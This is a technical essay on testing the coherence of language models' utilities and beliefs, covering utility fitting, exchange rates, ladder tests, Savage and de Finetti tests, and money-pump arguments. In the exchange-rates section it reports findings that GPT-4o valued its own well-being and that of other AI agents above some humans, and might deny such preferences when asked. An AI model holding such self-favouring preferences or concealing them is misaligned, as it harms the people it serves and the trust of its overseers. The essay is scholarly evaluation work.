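To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were one more outcome, then compared it with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' fitted utilities. Some lotteries stated their probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Others left them implicit, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, whose fitted utility was compared with the average over individual candidates. For both kinds of lottery, the average difference between the two values was smaller in more capable models.

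This comparison tests expected utility and the noise model together. The paper's two versions also differ on what the fitted numbers mean. The February version states that utility is unique up to positive affine transformations, while the NeurIPS version says up to monotonic transformations. The NeurIPS statement is correct for choices between sure outcomes. But if any increasing transformation is allowed, averages of utilities are meaningless until the noise model fixes the scale.

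An expected-utility agent could fail the comparison if its choices are noisy. Suppose it values three options at 9, 5 and 1, where the second is a lottery with an even chance of the other two, and its odds of picking one option over another equal the ratio of their values. A Bradley-Terry model fits these choice frequencies perfectly, with utilities equal to the logarithms of the values, or 2.20, 1.61 and 0. The average utility of the lottery's two outcomes is 1.10, so the lottery's fitted utility appears to be 0.51 too high. Yet in every pair the agent usually picks the option with the higher expected value.

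The opposite mistake, passing an agent that violates independence, is also possible. The rank-dependent agent from the section on independence values a chance p of the best outcome at p². If its errors affect the square roots of these values, each lottery between the best and worst outcomes gets a fitted utility of exactly p, as expected utility requires, and the agent passes.

A small error in a capable model is therefore evidence for the combination of expected utility and normal noise, and a large error in a weaker model doesn't show which of them is wrong. A test with implicit lotteries also relies on an assumption about how likely the model thinks each candidate is. To avoid assuming normal noise, a tester can look for lotteries that the model picks exactly half the time against a sure outcome, because any F of the kind above treats a 50–50 split as equal utility. Once the tester has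 dealt with bias towards one answer letter, the fourth-outcome test from the previous section applies directly.

### Open-ended choices

All the questions so far required the model to answer with one of two letters. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. They then checked whether the model had named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time.

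This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the utilities predicted answers to a different kind of question. Its strength depends on how many options each question had, since a random guess is much less likely to pick the favourite out of ten than out of two. The result still only tests what models say they would do, since a model that names a painting has not given anything up to save it.

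### Exchange rates

The results that attracted the most concern are about human lives. To estimate how many units of one good a model would trade for another, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each good X,

U(N units of X) = a ln N + b,

with separate values of a and b for each good. They dropped a good when the curve fitted badly. For GPT-4o, they report that about 10 lives in the United States were worth 1 life in Japan, and about 10 Christian lives were worth 1 atheist life. Measured in years of healthy life, GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI agents above that of some named people. They add that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks outright, and they regard the rates as implicit in its many separate choices.

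The claim that a model is indifferent between 10 of X and 1 of Y doesn't depend on the utility scale, as the previous section explained. The published rates do depend on it, because they come from fitted curves. Two goods with equal utility satisfy

a₁ ln n + b₁ = a₂ ln m + b₂.

If the slopes a₁ and a₂ both equal a, the rate n/m is e^((b₂ − b₁)/a) at every quantity. If the slopes differ, the rate changes with the quantity, as it did for the apples and oranges in the previous section.

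A small slope can also produce extreme rates. One rate in the chart from February 2025 was 6.4 × 10²¹. A utility gap of 5 between two goods and a slope of 0.1 are enough to produce a rate about that large, since e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹. The related chart of fitted curves runs only from about a tenth of a healthy year to ten years, so no answer could have tested such a rate. The later version's chart omits that rate.

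Even a rate of 10 to 1 can come from weak preferences. Suppose a model's slope is 0.1 and the utility gap between a life in Japan and a life in the United States is 0.23. The rate is then e^(0.23/0.1) ≈ 10. If the combined noise of the two outcomes is 1, the model picks the Japanese life over the American one only 59% of the time, and picks ten American lives over one equally often. Saying that it values one group ten times as much would be misleading, because the rate mainly reflects how little its choices depend on the number of lives. A model with a slope of 1 and a gap of 2.3 has the same rate but makes both choices 99% of the time, so the choice frequencies would distinguish the two models.

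The problem of defining outcomes also arises when outcomes are described in sentences. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model interprets each description using its own beliefs about the world. A model that thinks cancer has already been cured, for example, may give little value to the news that it has been. They say this caused little distortion in practice, but a description of people in a particular country could also suggest how unusual or urgent their situation is.

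*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises the related concern that surveys of language models' cultural values often overlook systematic robustness checks. It tests whether the apparent values belong to the model or are artefacts of the evaluation. *Utility Engineering* addresses this concern with checks on language, wording and labels, and with the argument that always choosing the same letter expresses indifference. Those checks support the overall ranking of outcomes, but a rate between two countries needs its own check, because a high correlation over many varied outcomes can hide a large change in one small utility gap.

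The most direct check is to ask the model to choose between ten lives in one country and one life in the other, with the options presented in both orders, and see which it usually picks. Adding "equally good" as a third answer would show whether the model treats the lives differently only when it has to pick one group.

### Seven-step ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that one can often fit a utility function to a fixed set of answers. They argue that a better test is whether preferences extend to new cases, and they apply the idea behind sweetening: if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B.

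The researchers took the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* and kept those with a quality that could vary by degrees. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision, and a judge model, GPT-5.5, then checked that the steps were in a clear order. The researchers kept 100 of the 146 ladders. They compared each step with the same 30 statements, asking about each pair ten times in each order at a temperature of zero. This took about 420,000 questions per model.

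Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement S gives a curve of seven win rates. Strict monotonicity is the share of a model's 3,000 curves in which the win rate never falls from one step to the next. It averaged 59.5% over 16 model configurations, ranging from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, which lacks the usual training to act as an assistant, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so they seem to have understood the ladders.

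| Strict monotonicity | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Letting a model reason before answering raised its score in five of the six cases and lowered it for GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4-Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the small Llama-3.1-8B, at 60.0%, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge from capability, though they note that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

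For each ladder, they also fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the pairs of step and comparison statement, then used it to predict the model's choices on the rest. Given one trial in which the model picked the ladder statement and one in which it didn't, the regression gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time on average. With the step labels shuffled, the figure was 66.4%, so the models do respond to the steps.

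### Incoherence or noise?

The triangle inequality gives a good reason to expect win rates to rise. If a model always picks step 6 over step 5, step 6 must win at least as often as step 5 against any statement S. If it picks step 6 over step 5 only 97% of the time, step 6's win rate against S may be up to 3 percentage points lower than step 5's. A larger fall in the true frequencies would rule out every mixture of transitive rankings, including every Thurstone and Bradley-Terry model.

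However, the experiment estimates each frequency from only 20 answers, so the smallest possible fall between steps is 5 points, or one answer, and a fall of that size makes the whole curve fail. Suppose a model's true win rate against S is 99% at all seven steps because it slips on one answer in a hundred, independently each time. The model has no true reversals, but only about 31% of its estimated curves would pass. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a coherent curve with win rates rising from 0.10 to 0.90. If those were the true rates and the 20 answers at each step were independent, fewer than half of the estimated curves would pass.

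Scoring whole curves also makes individual failures look more common than they are. If each of the six steps up the ladder reversed independently, the average score of 59.5% would mean about 8% of the steps were reversed, and the best model's 80.1% would mean fewer than 4%.

The temperature of zero complicates this defence. A model that always gives its most likely answer should mostly repeat itself, so the ten answers in each order are closer to one answer than to ten independent ones. Sampling noise is then lower than in the calculations above, and a reversal is more likely to be a stable feature of how the model responds to that exact wording. Models can still vary at this setting, especially if they write out their reasoning first. The published averages don't show how many reversals would recur in a second run.

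Ajayi and colleagues give two other reasons to think the failures are real. One is that win rates have a strong upward trend. The closest rising curve explains 93% of their variation on average, and a statistical test for ordered differences detects a trend in 77.2% of the curves. Together with the prediction test, these results show that the models don't ignore the steps. They don't rule out a coherent model with some noise, which would produce both a clear trend and occasional dips. Simulating such a model, with noise estimated from repeated runs, would provide the missing comparison.

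Their other reason is that failures cluster by topic. Without reasoning, average scores ranged from 38% on personal freedom to 68% on life and species, and they argue that noise would spread failures evenly. But noise causes more reversals where comparisons are close or steps are small, so it could also produce clusters. These two topics had only three and four ladders.

A high score can also mislead. A model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of exactly 50% at every step and score 100%. A model that always preferred one topic to another, whatever the details, would also score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, and with reasoning only 58.0% of them showed a significant ordered trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Part of its high score may therefore come from ignoring the steps when it compares different topics. GLM-4.5 Base had a significant trend in 87.4%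 of its curves. Its score was based on the probabilities it assigned to each answer, which presumably tie less often than counts out of 20, and the criterion allows ties. Seven different win rates in random order would rise throughout only once in 5,040 cases, so a score of 10.1% is still far above chance.

It would be fairer to count a reversal only if step 5 usually beats S, S usually beats step 6 and step 6 usually beats step 5, with all three majorities recurring in a second run. That pattern violates weak stochastic transitivity, and the near-certain preference for step 6 over step 5 makes it hard to explain as a mixture of rankings. Some such reversals would be compatible with the 92% accuracy of GPT-4o's fitted utilities. Random pairs from a varied list mostly test whether a model's broad ranking is stable, while the ladders test whether the model consistently takes small improvements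 into account.

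## When probabilities are not given

The lotteries in earlier sections came with known probabilities, but agents usually act on their own estimates of them. If an AI agent pays for a backup server, it may think the main server is likely to fail, or it may think failure is unlikely but would be very bad. The payment is evidence about a belief and a utility together, so we can't test one without assuming something about the other.

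### Savage's theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. A state settles everything the agent is uncertain about, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. If an agent's preferences over all acts satisfy Savage's axioms, there are a single probability measure P and a utility function u such that, for acts with finitely many consequences,

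f ≽ g exactly when Σ P(f = x)u(x) ≥ Σ P(g = x)u(x),

where P(f = x) is the probability that act f leads to consequence x. The utility function is again unique up to positive affine transformation.

Observed choices can violate some of the axioms. One is the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to independence. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, the preference between them shouldn't change when those consequences are replaced with others that are the same for both acts. Two choices are enough to violate this principle, as in Ellsberg's example below.

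But the axioms also cover acts that nobody could offer. If "walking home in sunshine" is a consequence, the axioms require an act that leads to it in every state, including those where it rains all day. No choice data can test the agent's preferences about this act.

Savage also assumes that we can divide the states as finely as we like. Under this axiom, if the agent prefers f to g, then for any consequence x, however terrible, we can split the states into finitely many events, each small enough that replacing f's or g's consequence with x on any one of them leaves the preference unchanged. As with continuity, no finite record can refute this axiom, because a finer division might still work.

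This assumption can still add testable content to the other axioms. Suppose an agent bets on a race between five horses and makes these choices, all strict:

| Preferred bet: the winner is | Rejected bet: the winner is |
| --- | --- |
| 1 or 3 | 4 |
| 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 or 5 |
| 2 or 5 | 1, 3 or 4 |

Each horse appears as often among the preferred bets as among the rejected ones, so the probabilities of the preferred bets and of the rejected bets have the same sum. No probabilities can therefore make every preferred bet more likely to win. Yet Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg proved in 1959 that, with only five states, choices like these fit a complete and transitive ranking of all 32 possible bets that also satisfies the sure-thing principle. If the agent's preferences must also extend to endlessly divisible states, Savage's theorem implies that a probability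 measure represents them, so the agent cannot make these four choices.

### Belief and utility weights

Savage's unique probability depends on the assumption that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Consider an agent that gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each and values money equally in both. A second agent thinks the chance of rain is 0.8, but multiplies its utility by 0.625 if it rains and by 2.5 if it is dry. For an act worth a in rain and b in dry weather,

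0.5 × 1 × a + 0.5 × 1 × b = 0.8 × 0.625 × a + 0.2 × 2.5 × b.

The agents therefore always make the same choice, so no bet can show which of them we are observing. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind analysed this problem in 1983. Savage's axioms require the agent to rank consequences in the same order in every state, but multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number doesn't change their order.

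It may not be obvious which consequences have constant value. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in 1990 using two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state. In the weather example, suppose a token buys $4 if it rains and $1 if it is dry. The first agent's choices imply a unique probability of rain once we decide which currency has constant value, but that probability is 50% if we choose the dollar and 80% if we choose the token.

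An observer who infers an AI agent's beliefs from its bets relies on a convention about utility. Asking the agent for its probabilities provides another kind of evidence, but the stated probabilities may not be coherent with one another, and the agent may not act on them.

### De Finetti's test of stated probabilities

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a stated probability as a price at which the agent will take either side of a bet. If the agent says that event E has probability p, a bettor may choose a stake b and gain b(1 − p) if E happens and −bp if it doesn't. A negative stake reverses the bet. De Finetti proved that some probability measure fits all the agent's statements if and only if no combination of stakes guarantees the agent a loss. (Whether such a loss shows that the agent is irrational is a matter for the next section.)

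Andrews explains how to turn this theorem into a linear program. Given probabilities pᵢ for events Eᵢ, it finds the bettor's best guaranteed profit t:

maximise t, subject to Σ bᵢ(Eᵢ(s) − pᵢ) ≥ t in every state s, and Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1,

where Eᵢ(s) is 1 if Eᵢ happens in state s and 0 otherwise. The limit on total stakes stops the profit from growing without bound.

Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6. The bettor sells the model half a unit of each bet for 0.3 apiece, collecting 0.6. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the bettor pays out 0.5 and keeps 0.1. No other stakes with the same total guarantee more. This guaranteed profit also measures how far the stated probabilities are from coherence, because the dual of the program finds the smallest number d such that changing each probability by at most d makes them all fit one probability measure. Here d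 is 0.1, and both probabilities fall to 0.5.

The test doesn't use information about what actually happened. A model that gives rain a 90% chance and no rain a 10% chance every day passes, even in a desert where it rarely rains.

Andrews reports that in 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found systematic incoherence in several families of language models. Paleka and colleagues (2025) checked logically related forecasts, including negations, conjunctions and conditional probabilities, for consistency. According to Andrews, they found substantial violations even in models that reason at length, and they also found that more consistent models made more accurate forecasts.

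The simplest such check is whether the chances a model gives for success and failure add up to 100%. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models about 60 scenarios, such as someone passing or not passing an exam. The average sum exceeded 100% by 4.2 to 16.6 percentage points for 14 models, and fell short by 5.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the sure loss is half the gap, an average excess of 16.6 points means an average loss of at least 8.3 cents per dollar staked. The gap disappeared when the scenario stated the probability.

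Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic when its probabilities for success and failure add up to more than 100%, and pessimistic when they add up to less. This doesn't follow, because the sum treats success and failure alike. A model that gives success 50% and failure 65% counts as optimistic, although it would be more natural to say it exaggerates the risk of failure. The results are still good evidence of incoherence. Each model's sums mostly miss 100% in the same direction, so random variation can't explain the gaps.

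Five of the models also answered questions about conjunctions, and they rated "A and B" as more likely than A in up to 10% of cases. Much more often, in 27–47% of cases, their probabilities moved the wrong way as the evidence got stronger. This wouldn't be incoherent under de Finetti's test, because the laws of probability don't determine which conclusions a piece of evidence supports.

### Whether stated beliefs explain choices

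A model might not act on the probabilities it states, so their coherence or incoherence may not show whether it bets sensibly. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the connection between statements and decisions in four medical tasks. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

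If the stated probability reflects all of the model's information about whether a patient has the condition, its decision should not help us predict the condition any better. Suppose the model reports a 30% probability for each patient in a large group but diagnoses only some of them. If 40% of the diagnosed patients turn out to have the condition and only 20% of the others do, the model acted on information that its stated probability left out.

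A model that reported random probabilities and acted at random would pass this check. Yamin and colleagues therefore also test whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They don't assume they know the model's utilities, and they allow for noisy choices. Apart from a technicality about the form of the noise, both conditions hold if and only if some noisy utility maximiser with the stated beliefs would produce the same data.

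The proof requires utility to depend only on the action and on whether the patient has the condition. If utility could also depend on the patient's other details, Shah's construction, applied to patients instead of histories, would give a utility function that fits any set of decisions.

The tests used 200 patients per task and covered GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information about the patient's condition that the stated probabilities lacked. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced prediction error by 15% on average for Llama and by 5–6% for the others. Decisions moved clearly in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly in the wrong direction only for Llama on the fever task.

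These failures can occur even when a model is not hiding or ignoring its beliefs. In the example above, the model might believe the probability is 20% for some patients and 40% for others, but report a rounded 30% for all of them. Its decisions would then reveal more than its reports, even though it acted consistently on its beliefs. Rounding of this kind could explain the small discrepancies in the stronger models.

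Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities were coherent. For example, if half of a group of patients have a fever, and a model gives the condition a 30% chance with fever and 10% without, it should give a 20% chance when it doesn't know whether a patient has a fever. The models' errors on such questions were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical predictor trained on the data. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on the coherence tests, so a coherence test is a poor substitute for testing whether a model acts on its beliefs.

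Models' decisions can appear to follow their stated probabilities more closely when the decision is a simple gamble. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about whether to take on contracts were approximately rational given the chances of success they stated. The paper assumed only that the models maximise expected utility, for some utility function that increases with profit.

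In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat every answer, including a stated probability, as a noisy sign of an underlying belief. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions, three about probabilities and 13 about decisions. They then inferred a single number for the model's belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

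A single number can encode any set of answers if the rule connecting it to them is complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder therefore require the chance of each decision to rise steadily with the belief. Under this restriction, the predictions for the most capable models still put two cases in the right order 80–95% of the time. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

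Some of the decisions were equivalent for an agent that maximises expected payoff. For example, such an agent would accept a bet that wins two points or loses one whenever the probability of winning exceeds one third, so offering the bet is equivalent to telling the agent to act above that probability. GPT-5.6 Terra treated such versions almost alike, while weaker models often required a higher probability when the question mentioned a bet. Risk aversion could explain this, so the difference doesn't show that those models lacked a stable belief.

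A model's beliefs can also change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for roughly half the variation in the answers. A tester who combines answers from separate runs may therefore be combining different beliefs, and could mistake the result for incoherence.

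### The Echenique-Saito test

We can test beliefs and utilities together without asking for either, by letting the agent buy claims that pay $1 in a particular state. Suppose it makes two purchases:

| Purchase | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 | 4 |

Some utility function over bundles of claims fits these purchases. The agent could have afforded the second bundle when it bought the first, but not the first when it bought the second, so there is no cycle in its revealed preferences. The test concerns the narrower theory that the agent maximises P(rain)u(r) + P(dry)u(d), where r and d are its payoffs in rain and in dry weather, and u is the utility of money.

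Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, assume that u increases with money and that the agent is risk-averse, so an extra dollar is worth no more to it as its payoff grows. Write u′(x) for the value of an extra dollar when the payoff is x. If the agent spends its budget in the best way, then for every claim it buys,

P(s)u′(x) = λ × (price of a claim on state s),

where λ is the value of an extra dollar of budget at that purchase. Otherwise it could do better by selling some claims and buying others.

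For the first purchase, dividing the equation for rain by the one for dry weather gives

P(rain)u′(10) / P(dry)u′(8) = 2.

The agent bought more of the expensive claim, so it must think rain is likely. Risk aversion means u′(10) is at most u′(8), so P(rain) must be at least twice P(dry), which makes it at least ⅔. The same calculation for the second purchase gives a probability of rain of at most ⅓, so no single belief is consistent with both purchases.

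Echenique and Saito's general condition combines such comparisons so that everything unobserved cancels. Take any list of pairs of payoffs, from any purchases and states, in which

- the left payoff in each pair is larger than the right one
- each state appears equally often on the left and on the right
- each purchase appears equally often on the left and on the right.

For the record to pass, the product of the prices of the claims on the left, divided by the product of the prices on the right, must not exceed 1. Balancing the states cancels the probabilities, and balancing the purchases cancels the λs. This leaves a product of ratios of u′, each at most 1 because of risk aversion. In the example, the pairs are (10, 8) and (4, 2), and the prices give (2 × 2)/(1 × 1) = 4, so the record fails.

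A finite record passes for every such list if and only if a belief that gives every state a positive probability and a risk-averse utility function together fit every purchase. A computer can test this without checking each list, because taking logarithms makes the equations linear, and a linear program can then determine whether they have a solution.

Even if an agent passes the test perfectly, its choices don't show how much of the weight it puts on each state comes from belief and how much from utility. An agent that gives rain a 50% chance and one that gives it an 80% chance would buy the same claims if their utility weights offset the difference in belief. The test can detect state-dependent utility only when the shape of the utility function differs between states, as it might for a farmer who needs money more urgently in a drought.

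Risk aversion is an auxiliary assumption, so an agent can fail a test that includes it simply because the agent enjoys gambling. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique 2019) describes a method by Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou that avoids this assumption. The method tests whether each chosen bundle is the best affordable one among bundles whose payoffs are all either zero or found in the record. When probabilities are known, the test requires solving only linear inequalities, but for some other models the computation can become impractical.

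### Measuring the size of a violation

Andrews proposes a graded version that ignores small differences between payoffs. For a number e between 0 and 1, a pair counts only if e times the left payoff is larger than the right one. The score E is the largest e at which the record passes. In the weather example, lowering e to 0.8 excludes the pair (10, 8) and removes the violation, so E = 0.8. If the agent had bought 8.1 rain claims instead of 10, E would be about 0.99.

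The perturbation measure in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* would be the same for those two records, because it depends on the prices and the order of the payoffs but not on the sizes of the payoffs. It measures how much beliefs, prices or utilities would have to vary between purchases to explain the choices. Andrews prefers E for training because small changes in a model's purchases produce small changes in the score. The perturbation measure may be more informative for diagnosing a failure, since it shows how unstable the agent's beliefs would have to be.

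Echenique, Imai and Saito ran tests of this kind on people in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*. Most subjects' choices fitted some utility function. They also responded to prices in the direction that subjective expected utility predicts, but too weakly to be consistent with it.

In August 2026, Andrews wrote that such tests on language models appeared not to exist. Smolin and Wilder's later study doesn't fill the gap, because it uses yes-or-no decisions, most of them with a payoff or decision rule in the question. The portfolio choices that Buchanan and Foster gave to models don't fill it either, because they came with stated returns and risks, so the models didn't have to rely on their own beliefs. (The section on tests of the axioms covers budget choices, which test for some utility function but not for a belief.)

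A suitable experiment would cost little to run. The tester would describe a few states, offer the model claims on them at many prices, and keep the model in one role throughout. Andrews also recommends wording the same problem in several ways. Given Smolin and Wilder's results, it would help to start every question from the same written reasoning, or to measure how much the model's purchases vary with the reasoning.

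### Ambiguity aversion

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a different reason for failing these tests. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice requires P(red) > P(black), and the second requires P(black) > P(red). The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets only adds the same prize for yellow to each bet in the first pair.

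People who choose this way seem to avoid bets with unknown chances, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility (1989) allows for it by giving the agent a set of probability distributions instead of one. The agent evaluates each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the chance of black could be anything from 0 to ⅔, a bet on black might have no chance of winning, while a bet on red has a ⅓ chance. A bet on "black or yellow" has a known ⅔ chance, while "red or yellow" could have only ⅓. A maxmin agent therefore makes both of Ellsberg's choices.

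De Finetti's test can also wrongly report a sure loss when an agent is ambiguity-averse. Suppose a maxmin agent thinks the chance of rain is between 40% and 60%. It would pay up to 0.4 for a bet on rain and up to 0.4 for a bet on no rain. If we read those prices as probabilities, they add up to only 0.8 and the linear program reports a sure loss of 0.1. But the agent would not sell either bet for 0.4, so nobody could impose that loss on it. The test assumes that the agent would buy or sell each bet at the same price. The low sums from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 might reflect cautious estimates of this kind, but we can't tell from Cho and Koshiyama's questions.

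Ambiguity aversion can't explain the purchases in the weather example. When the agent buys more rain claims than dry ones, the worst case is the lowest probability of rain in its set, which must be at least ⅔ to fit the first purchase. When it buys more dry claims, the worst case is the highest probability of rain, which must be at most ⅓ to fit the second. No set meets both requirements, because its lowest probability can't exceed its highest. Echenique and Saito prove that with two states and two purchases, maxmin and subjective expected utility allow exactly the same records. With more purchases, a maxmin agent can violate their condition for subjective expected utility.

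Another weaker theory, probabilistic sophistication, keeps a single belief but gives up expected utility. It requires only that the agent care about the probability of each payoff and prefer better chances of more money. Echenique and Saito give an example that distinguishes it from the other theories. An agent buys two claims on each of two states when claims on the first and second cost $1 and $2 respectively, then buys eight claims on the first state and none on the second when both cost $1. The table compares this record with the weather example, assuming risk aversion throughout.

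| Theory | Weather example | Echenique and Saito's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some utility function over bundles | allowed | allowed |
| A separate utility function for each state | allowed | ruled out |
| Probabilistic sophistication | ruled out | allowed |
| Maxmin expected utility | ruled out | ruled out |
| Subjective expected utility | ruled out | ruled out |

A model could therefore fail the Echenique-Saito test because its beliefs are unstable, its utility depends on the state, or it combines stable beliefs and utilities in some other way. Testing the weaker theories on the same purchases helps narrow down the reason. Echenique explains that maxmin has an exact finite test of this kind only for two states. Andrews also mentions variational preferences, a broader class that includes maxmin.

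Tak and colleagues found signs of ambiguity aversion in language models, so such comparisons would be worth making. Some people might even want an AI system to be cautious when it doesn't know the probabilities, and they wouldn't consider failing the stricter test a fault. But ambiguity aversion shouldn't be the default explanation for a failure. In Echenique and colleagues' experiment on people, maxmin explained no more of the choices than subjective expected utility did.

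## Money pumps and the prediction that capable agents will be coherent

De Finetti's theorem links incoherent probabilities to a guaranteed loss. Many writers on AI safety think that incoherent preferences lead to losses too, and use this to predict how advanced AI agents will behave. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed in 2008 that we can always represent a system as maximising expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Their argument has this form:

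1. An agent that cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies, which leave it worse off by its own preferences than another plan it could have followed.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI agents will be representable as expected-utility maximisers.

Arbital's reference page *Coherence theorems* gives the usual reason for premise 2, which is that whatever process makes an AI powerful will probably also remove any self-defeating behaviour that humans can see.

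The argument connects three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's preferences satisfy the axioms | Choices that break an axiom, such as a cycle of strict preferences |
| Nobody can exploit the agent | Trades that it accepts and that leave it worse off by its own preferences |
| Training or selection removes exploitability | Later or more capable agents that accept the same losing trades as often |

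Exploitability here means a loss that comes from the structure of the agent's preferences. It does not include losses from being deceived, which can happen even to an agent that satisfies every axiom.

### Pumping a preference cycle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one unit of money for each swap to an option it prefers. It starts with C and 10 units.

1. It pays one unit to swap C for B, leaving 9.
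2. It pays one unit to swap B for A, leaving 8.
3. It pays one unit to swap A for C, leaving 7.

The agent has C again and is three units poorer. It could have kept C and all 10 units by refusing every trade.

This pump works only on an agent that considers one trade at a time. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance, and the offers stop when it refuses one. It can see that if it buys A, it will then buy C back, so at the second trade it is choosing between B with 9 units and C with 7. It keeps B, which it prefers to its starting position.

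A different sequence of offers exploits an agent that plans ahead. At the first step, the agent can take A for a fee of one unit or continue. At the second, it can take B for free or continue. At the third, it chooses between A and C, both free. The agent would choose C at the third step, so at the second it would take B to avoid ending up with C. Its first choice is therefore between B and A with the fee, and it pays the fee, even though it could have had A for free by continuing twice and then choosing A.

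The agent could avoid this loss too by resolving to take A at the last step, but then it would have to act against its preference for C over A. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, concludes from money pumps that cyclic preferences are irrational, but that doesn't establish whether an AI agent will have them.

### Independence and continuity

Yudkowsky's pump for independence uses a version of the Allais problem. Gamble A pays $1 million for certain, and gamble B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. The agent prefers A to B. But if a coin toss first decides whether it gets to play, the agent prefers B, because it prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million.

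A switch determines which gamble the agent will play if the coin lands tails. It starts at A, and the agent can pay a cent to change it before the toss and another cent to change it afterwards. What happens depends on how the agent plans:

| How the agent plans | Before the toss | After tails | Result after tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One choice at a time | pays for B | pays for A | $1 million minus two cents |
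| Foresees that it would switch back | leaves A | leaves A | $1 million |
| Sticks to its original plan | pays for B | keeps B | 90% chance of $5 million, minus one cent |

Only the agent in the first row is certain to lose money; if the coin lands heads, it has wasted one cent. A tester could get the agent in the second row to overpay by offering to lock the switch at B for an extra cent. It would then pay two cents for a gamble it could have had for one by not switching back. The agent in the third row avoids both losses, but after tails it has to keep B even though it would choose A if it made the choice afresh. So an agent that violates independence can avoid sure losses by sticking to its earlier plans, and a tester who sees no losses can't infer that the agent satisfies independence.

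An agent that violates only continuity, like the one that puts avoiding a forbidden event above everything else, doesn't need such a commitment. Because it satisfies the other three axioms, its best plan at the start remains its best plan later. It will pay a dollar to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of the event, but this is a good trade by its own preferences. Since it has no ordinary utility function, it is a counterexample to premise 1.

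### Pumping incomplete preferences

The agent in the draft-report example preferred A⁺ (draft A with a typo corrected) to A, but couldn't compare either with draft B. Suppose the agent has A⁺, and a tester offers to swap A⁺ for B, and then B for A. If the agent accepts both offers, it ends up with A, which it likes less than the A⁺ it started with.

In the cycle pump, the agent's preferences favour every trade. Here they favour neither, so the pump needs further assumptions:

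- The agent sometimes accepts a swap between options it can't compare.
- Its response to the second offer doesn't depend on having given up A⁺.
- It preferred A⁺ to A throughout.

An agent that flips a coin at each offer ends up with A a quarter of the time. It can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After it turns down A⁺, it refuses A and keeps B. This policy doesn't make the agent act against a preference, because it has no preference between A and B.

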